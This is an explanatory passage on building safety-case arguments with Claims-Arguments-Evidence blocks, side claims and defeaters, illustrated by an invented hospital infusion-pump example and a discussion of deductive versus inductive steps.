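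The objection about false precision is harder to answer. "95% confident of at most 0.1 overdoses a year" sounds like the result of a measurement but may be one engineer's hunch. Greenwell and colleagues include "pseudo-precision" in their list of fallacies for this reason.

The 0.1 is a limit the hospital chooses to accept, like a speed limit, so it can be exact without any evidence. The 95% is a statement about the evidence and should be only as exact as the evidence allows. If the engineers can't defend a number, they should write "fairly confident, mainly because of two years of records from a similar ward", which is vaguer but gives a reviewer specific evidence to question.

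A claim may also be precise because it leaves things out. The hospital's claim covers only tenfold overdoses, since they are easy to define and find in the records. A fivefold overdose can also kill a patient, but the claim would stay true even if fivefold overdoses became common. The hospital should therefore keep a broader claim about the risk from wrong doses at the top of the argument and use the count of tenfold overdoses to support it. It then has to argue that the count is a good guide to that risk.

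## Justifying the step from one meaning of "safe" to another

Replacing "safe" with "meets requirements 1 to 40" in one claim of a safety case and with "serious overdoses are rare" in another lets readers see that the claims differ, but they still need a reason to believe that one supports the other. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) has standard types of step, called building blocks, and each includes a place to state that reason.

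### Five building blocks

Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014), in *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, derived the blocks from the structure of real cases. Each block contains a claim, whatever supports it, and an explanation of why that support is enough. There are five:

- **Concretion** replaces a loose claim with a precise one.
- **Substitution** argues from one property to another, or from one object to another.
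- **Decomposition** splits a claim into parts, such as one subclaim for each hazard.
- **Calculation** works out a number in the claim from numbers in the subclaims.
- **Evidence incorporation** connects a claim to a piece of evidence, such as a test log.

A classroom exercise shows why concretion matters. *Is Chocolate Good for You-or, Is the Cloud Secure?* (Netkachova and Bloomfield, 2017) describes asking one team of students to argue that chocolate is good for you and another to argue that it is bad. Both teams found scientific papers and built a convincing case, which was possible because neither claim specified the kind of chocolate, the amount, or who was eating it.

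The students then wanted to show that a cloud computing service was "secure". Their teachers' concretion, or more precise version, of this claim names the service, the organisation, the data and the devices. It still requires a "sufficient" level of security, so a second concretion must state what is sufficient. A concretion can also leave out what made people care about the loose claim, as the hospital's count of tenfold overdoses left out fivefold ones.

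A substitution block in a safety argument uses property A of one object to justify property B of another. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) states that usually only the property or the object changes, not both. The block makes the change visible and requires a justification for it.

In one of their examples, from the Second World War, the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its aircraft. Aircraft that had returned from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and only 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. But the Air Force cared about survival, and to draw conclusions about that from the damage, it needed the premise that hits are most dangerous where returning aircraft have the most holes. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that the opposite was true. Aircraft with heavy engine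 damage had not come back, so the armour should go on the engines.

Evidence from tests usually needs two blocks for the same reason. In *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby recommend first stating the measured result, such as "the tests recorded no failure", and then using a substitution to reach a useful claim, such as "the software rarely fails on the ward".

### The side claim and its defeaters

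The premise that the Air Force needed is a *side claim*. In a CAE diagram it sits beside the box that explains the step, with its own evidence underneath. It states the conditions under which the subclaims are enough:

if the side claim is true, then (if the subclaims are true, the claim above is true).

This is logically equivalent to

if the side claim and the subclaims are all true, the claim above is true.

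The side claim is itself a subclaim. Writers keep it separate because the ordinary subclaims describe the system, while the side claim explains why those subclaims are enough to support the claim above. If the ordinary subclaims and the side claim together entail that claim, it can be false only if at least one of them is false, so a reviewer has a short list of sentences to challenge. If the writer suspects that something is missing but doesn't know what, *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) suggests adding an unsupported side claim, "something missing here", as a reminder.

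The blocks don't prevent equivocation by themselves. In Bloomfield and Rushby's software tool, a single box serves as the conclusion of one step and a premise of the step above, so its wording stays the same in both. But its meaning can still change between the steps, as can the meaning of a shared symbol in a formal proof, and only a person who reads the explanations of both steps will notice.

A *defeater* is a stated reason to doubt a claim or a step, and reviewers can attach one to a side claim. One defeater for the side claim "the tests represent use on the ward" would be that nobody has compared the tests with the ward's records, so the support is too weak. A stronger one would be that the records show frequent changes of rate during an extra dose and the tests include none. This would be evidence that the side claim is false.

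Someone then investigates the defeater and records the result. If the defeater was a false alarm, the record can stay in the case for later reviewers with the same worry. If it was valid, the engineers have to change the argument or the pump, or show that the remaining risk is small enough to accept.

### The infusion pump argument, rebuilt

Suppose the hospital wants to use the pump on three adult wards. Nurses on each ward start 20,000 infusions a year and enter one rate for each. The hospital will accept fewer than one serious overdose per million infusions, where "serious" means that the patient needs treatment for it. With 60,000 infusions a year, that is less than one every 16 years or so. (These figures, like the rest of the example, are invented.)

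The safety manager divides the allowance into 0.2 per million for software that deviates from its requirements, 0.5 for data entry errors and 0.3 for all other causes. The new argument needs seven steps, whereas the original had two, from the tests to the software and from the software to the ward.

| Claim | Support | Block | Side claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pump is safe on the three wards | Fewer than 1 serious overdose per million infusions there | Concretion | "Safe" refers only to overdoses here, and the hospital accepts any risk below that rate |
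| Fewer than 1 serious overdose per million infusions | Fewer than 0.2 from software deviations, 0.5 from entry errors and 0.3 from other causes | Calculation | Every serious overdose has at least one of these causes, and all three rates are for these wards |
| Fewer than 0.2 from software deviations | On the wards, the software deviates from its requirements in fewer than 0.2 infusions per million | Substitution | A deviation affects only the infusion in which it occurs |
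| On the wards, the software deviates in fewer than 0.2 infusions per million | No deviation in 15 million consecutive test infusions | Substitution | The tests are independent and represent use on the wards, and the wards use the tested version |
| No deviation in 15 million consecutive test infusions | The test log | Evidence incorporation | The checking program recognises every deviation, and the log leaves out no test |
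| Fewer than 0.5 from entry errors | 100 tenfold errors per million entries; the pump's dose limit blocks 99%, and a second nurse catches 70% of the rest | Calculation | The limit is on for every infusion, the nurses' figure is for errors that get past it, and no other entry error causes a serious overdose |
| Fewer than 0.3 from other causes | No such overdose in 10 million infusions on similar wards | Substitution | Staff there report every serious overdose, and the three wards have no additional causes |

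The word "safe" now appears only at the top of the argument. Even if the software were perfect, 0.8 of the allowance would still need to be justified. This was hidden in the original argument, where the software was the only support for the claim about the ward.

The word "consecutive" in the test claim also matters because, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out, almost any system will eventually pass a given number of tests if nobody counts the failures.

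An overdose can have two causes, such as a nurse's error and a software fault. The manager then counts it twice, which makes the total too high but doesn't weaken the argument. An overdose with none of the listed causes would be a problem. The category "other causes" rules this out by definition, but it is hard to find evidence about causes nobody has listed. For example, if the software follows a bad requirement, the overdose is neither a deviation nor an entry error, so it belongs in this category. Requirements have often been the problem in earlier accidents, and records from wards with a different pump provide no evidence about this pump's requirements.

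The entry-error step shows how a defeater can change the result. With the figures in the table, the rate is

100 × 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.3 per million,

which is within the allowance of 0.5. A reviewer then objects that the pump has a mode without a dose limit, for drugs that aren't on its list. The logs show that nurses use this mode for 2% of infusions. Those infusions alone contribute

100 × 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.6 per million,

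so the claim is false on the hospital's own figures. The manager could remove the mode, add the missing drugs to the list or arrange a better second check, but can't dismiss the problem as a small remaining risk.

The argument also has to account for doubt at each step. Suppose the engineers are 95% confident in each of the three rates. Bloomfield and Rushby give a cautious rule that the doubt about a claim is at most the sum of the doubts about the claims supporting it. The three 5% doubts add up to 15%, so the hospital can be at least 85% confident in the overall limit, minus any doubt about the side claim. If it wants 95% confidence, it needs stronger evidence for the parts.

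### How to support the software's share

By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that the software deviates in fewer than 0.2 infusions per million takes

3 / 0.0000002 = 15,000,000

representative infusions without a failure. The manufacturer's 10,000 clean tests support a limit of only 300 per million, which is 1,500 times too high.

Running more tests may be feasible. If a simulated infusion takes one second, 15 million of them take about 174 days on one machine. Showing that the tests represent infusions on the wards is much harder. The software might fail every time in situations that the tests leave out, so those situations would have to make up no more than one infusion in five million. Changes of rate during an extra dose occurred in one infusion in 50.

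Other evidence can help, but each kind has its own side claim:

- **Records from other hospitals.** If 750 similar wards have used the same software for a year, that is 15 million real infusions. Somebody must show that staff or the pumps' logs would have revealed a deviation, and that the three wards use the pump in the same way.
- **A mechanical flow limiter.** If a separate device stops 99 of every 100 overdoses that the software would cause, the software may deviate in 20 infusions per million. Testing then needs 150,000 clean infusions instead of 15 million. The side claim is that the limiter works even when the software fails, and that nobody adjusts it for patients who need a high flow.
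- **Proof, code review and automated analysis of the code.** These can support a claim that the software has no faults of a certain kind, or even that it has none at all. They depend on correct tools and on a match between the code that the engineers analysed and the program in the pump.

As with new airliners, a short test record supports much more if the engineers already have good reason to believe there are no critical faults. By Bloomfield and Rushby's rule, 10,000 clean tests of the pump would then support about another 90,000 infusions, or 18 months on the three wards. But "it will probably get through the next 18 months" is a different property from "it deviates in fewer than 0.2 infusions per million", so the hospital would have to change its claim or justify another substitution.

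Some doubts remain even with all this evidence. Nurses may start to use the pump in new ways, and a deviation may not show up in the logs. The engineers may also misjudge how confident they should be that the software has no faults. The manager can record these doubts and monitor the wards, but a stricter form of argument won't remove the doubts.

### The dispute over deductive steps

Bloomfield and Rushby want arguments to be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". They object that an inductive step, in which the subclaims only make the claim above more likely, leaves a doubt unstated. Making the step deductive forces the writer to state it, and reviewers can look for defeaters by asking how the subclaims could be true and the claim above false.

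Bloomfield and Rushby don't expect certainty from this approach, because the premises of a safety argument, and therefore its conclusion, are at best well supported. The philosopher Govier coined the name "natural language deductivism" for the approach as a criticism, because people often reason in weaker ways. Bloomfield and Rushby adopt the name "with pride", since an argument for putting a system into service should meet a higher standard than an argument in a debate.

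A sceptic can answer that anyone can make a bad step deductive by adding a bad side claim, such as "software that passes 10,000 tests is low-risk on the ward". All the doubt is then about that claim, which a tired reviewer may accept because it looks like a technicality.

The side claim can also contain the same change of meaning it was meant to expose. When a step deals with hazards one by one, the side claim must be that the engineers have identified all of them. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest supporting this claim with evidence that the engineers diligently used a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. This is evidence that they followed the method, but the side claim is that they found every hazard.

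Their tool makes easy acceptance more likely because it assumes reviewers agree with a step unless they attach a defeater. Bloomfield and Rushby considered a box for reviewers to tick but preferred defeaters, which have the advantage of recording the reason for a disagreement. But the diagram looks the same whether a reviewer studied a side claim and agreed with it or never read it. Recording who examined each side claim and what they checked would fix this without removing defeaters.

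Some numerical methods give a side claim too little weight. Graydon and Holloway examined a method for calculating confidence in a safety argument. When they lowered the confidence that the argument's list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.01%, confidence in the system's safety fell only from about 90.0% to 86.4%. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby multiply by confidence in the side claim instead, which gives 0.009%, though they would have rejected the argument before calculating anything.

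Multiplying can also give a side claim too much weight. In one of their examples, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and an analysis of the code gives 90%. If the two methods are independent, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so confidence is 99.5%. With 90% confidence in the side claim that they are sufficiently different and independent, it falls to about 89.5%, which is lower than testing gave alone. But if the methods merely overlap, the tests are still worth 95%. A fairer calculation is then

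0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95 ≈ 0.99.

The two sides mostly agree that the doubt ends up in the side claims. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the conditions in these claims are "often the main source of residual doubt", and they want reviewers to examine them explicitly. The two sides disagree about whether reviewers will do so. Deductive steps seem most useful where a safety argument changes property or subject, because a nurse or a pharmacist can then dispute the side claim. For a claim such as "we have found every hazard", it may be more honest to call the step inductive and explain how good the search was. Bloomfield and Rushby allow such exceptions, and Netkachova and Bloomfield had earlier accepted that judgements in these cases "will not always be purely deductive".

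### Do the blocks improve arguments?

The main publications about the blocks offer little evidence that the blocks make claims more precise. Bloomfield and Netkachova wrote in 2014 that they "might". Adelard, which Bloomfield helped found, says that they do in its *ASCE 5.1 datasheet*, which advertises software for drawing such arguments. In 2020 Bloomfield and Rushby reported some success in training engineers and managers, and planned to evaluate their method in industrial projects.

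The review of Google DeepMind's safety case used the method and added ten defeaters missing from the original. It had no comparison group, so the same reviewers might have found as many with just a list of questions.

Netkachova and Bloomfield's students were experienced security professionals. According to the teaching report, their cases had an average of 10 decompositions, 2 substitutions, 2 concretions and 19 evidence blocks. The students said the course had made them more careful about their own claims and more likely to question other people's. The report doesn't compare their work with that of students who didn't use the blocks.

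Those cases had only two substitution blocks for every 19 evidence blocks, so most of the evidence can't have had a separate step from what someone measured to what it meant. Bloomfield and Rushby recommended that step only later, so the students weren't ignoring their advice. But the figures show that people can use the blocks throughout a safety case and still rarely use substitution, the block designed for a change of property or subject.
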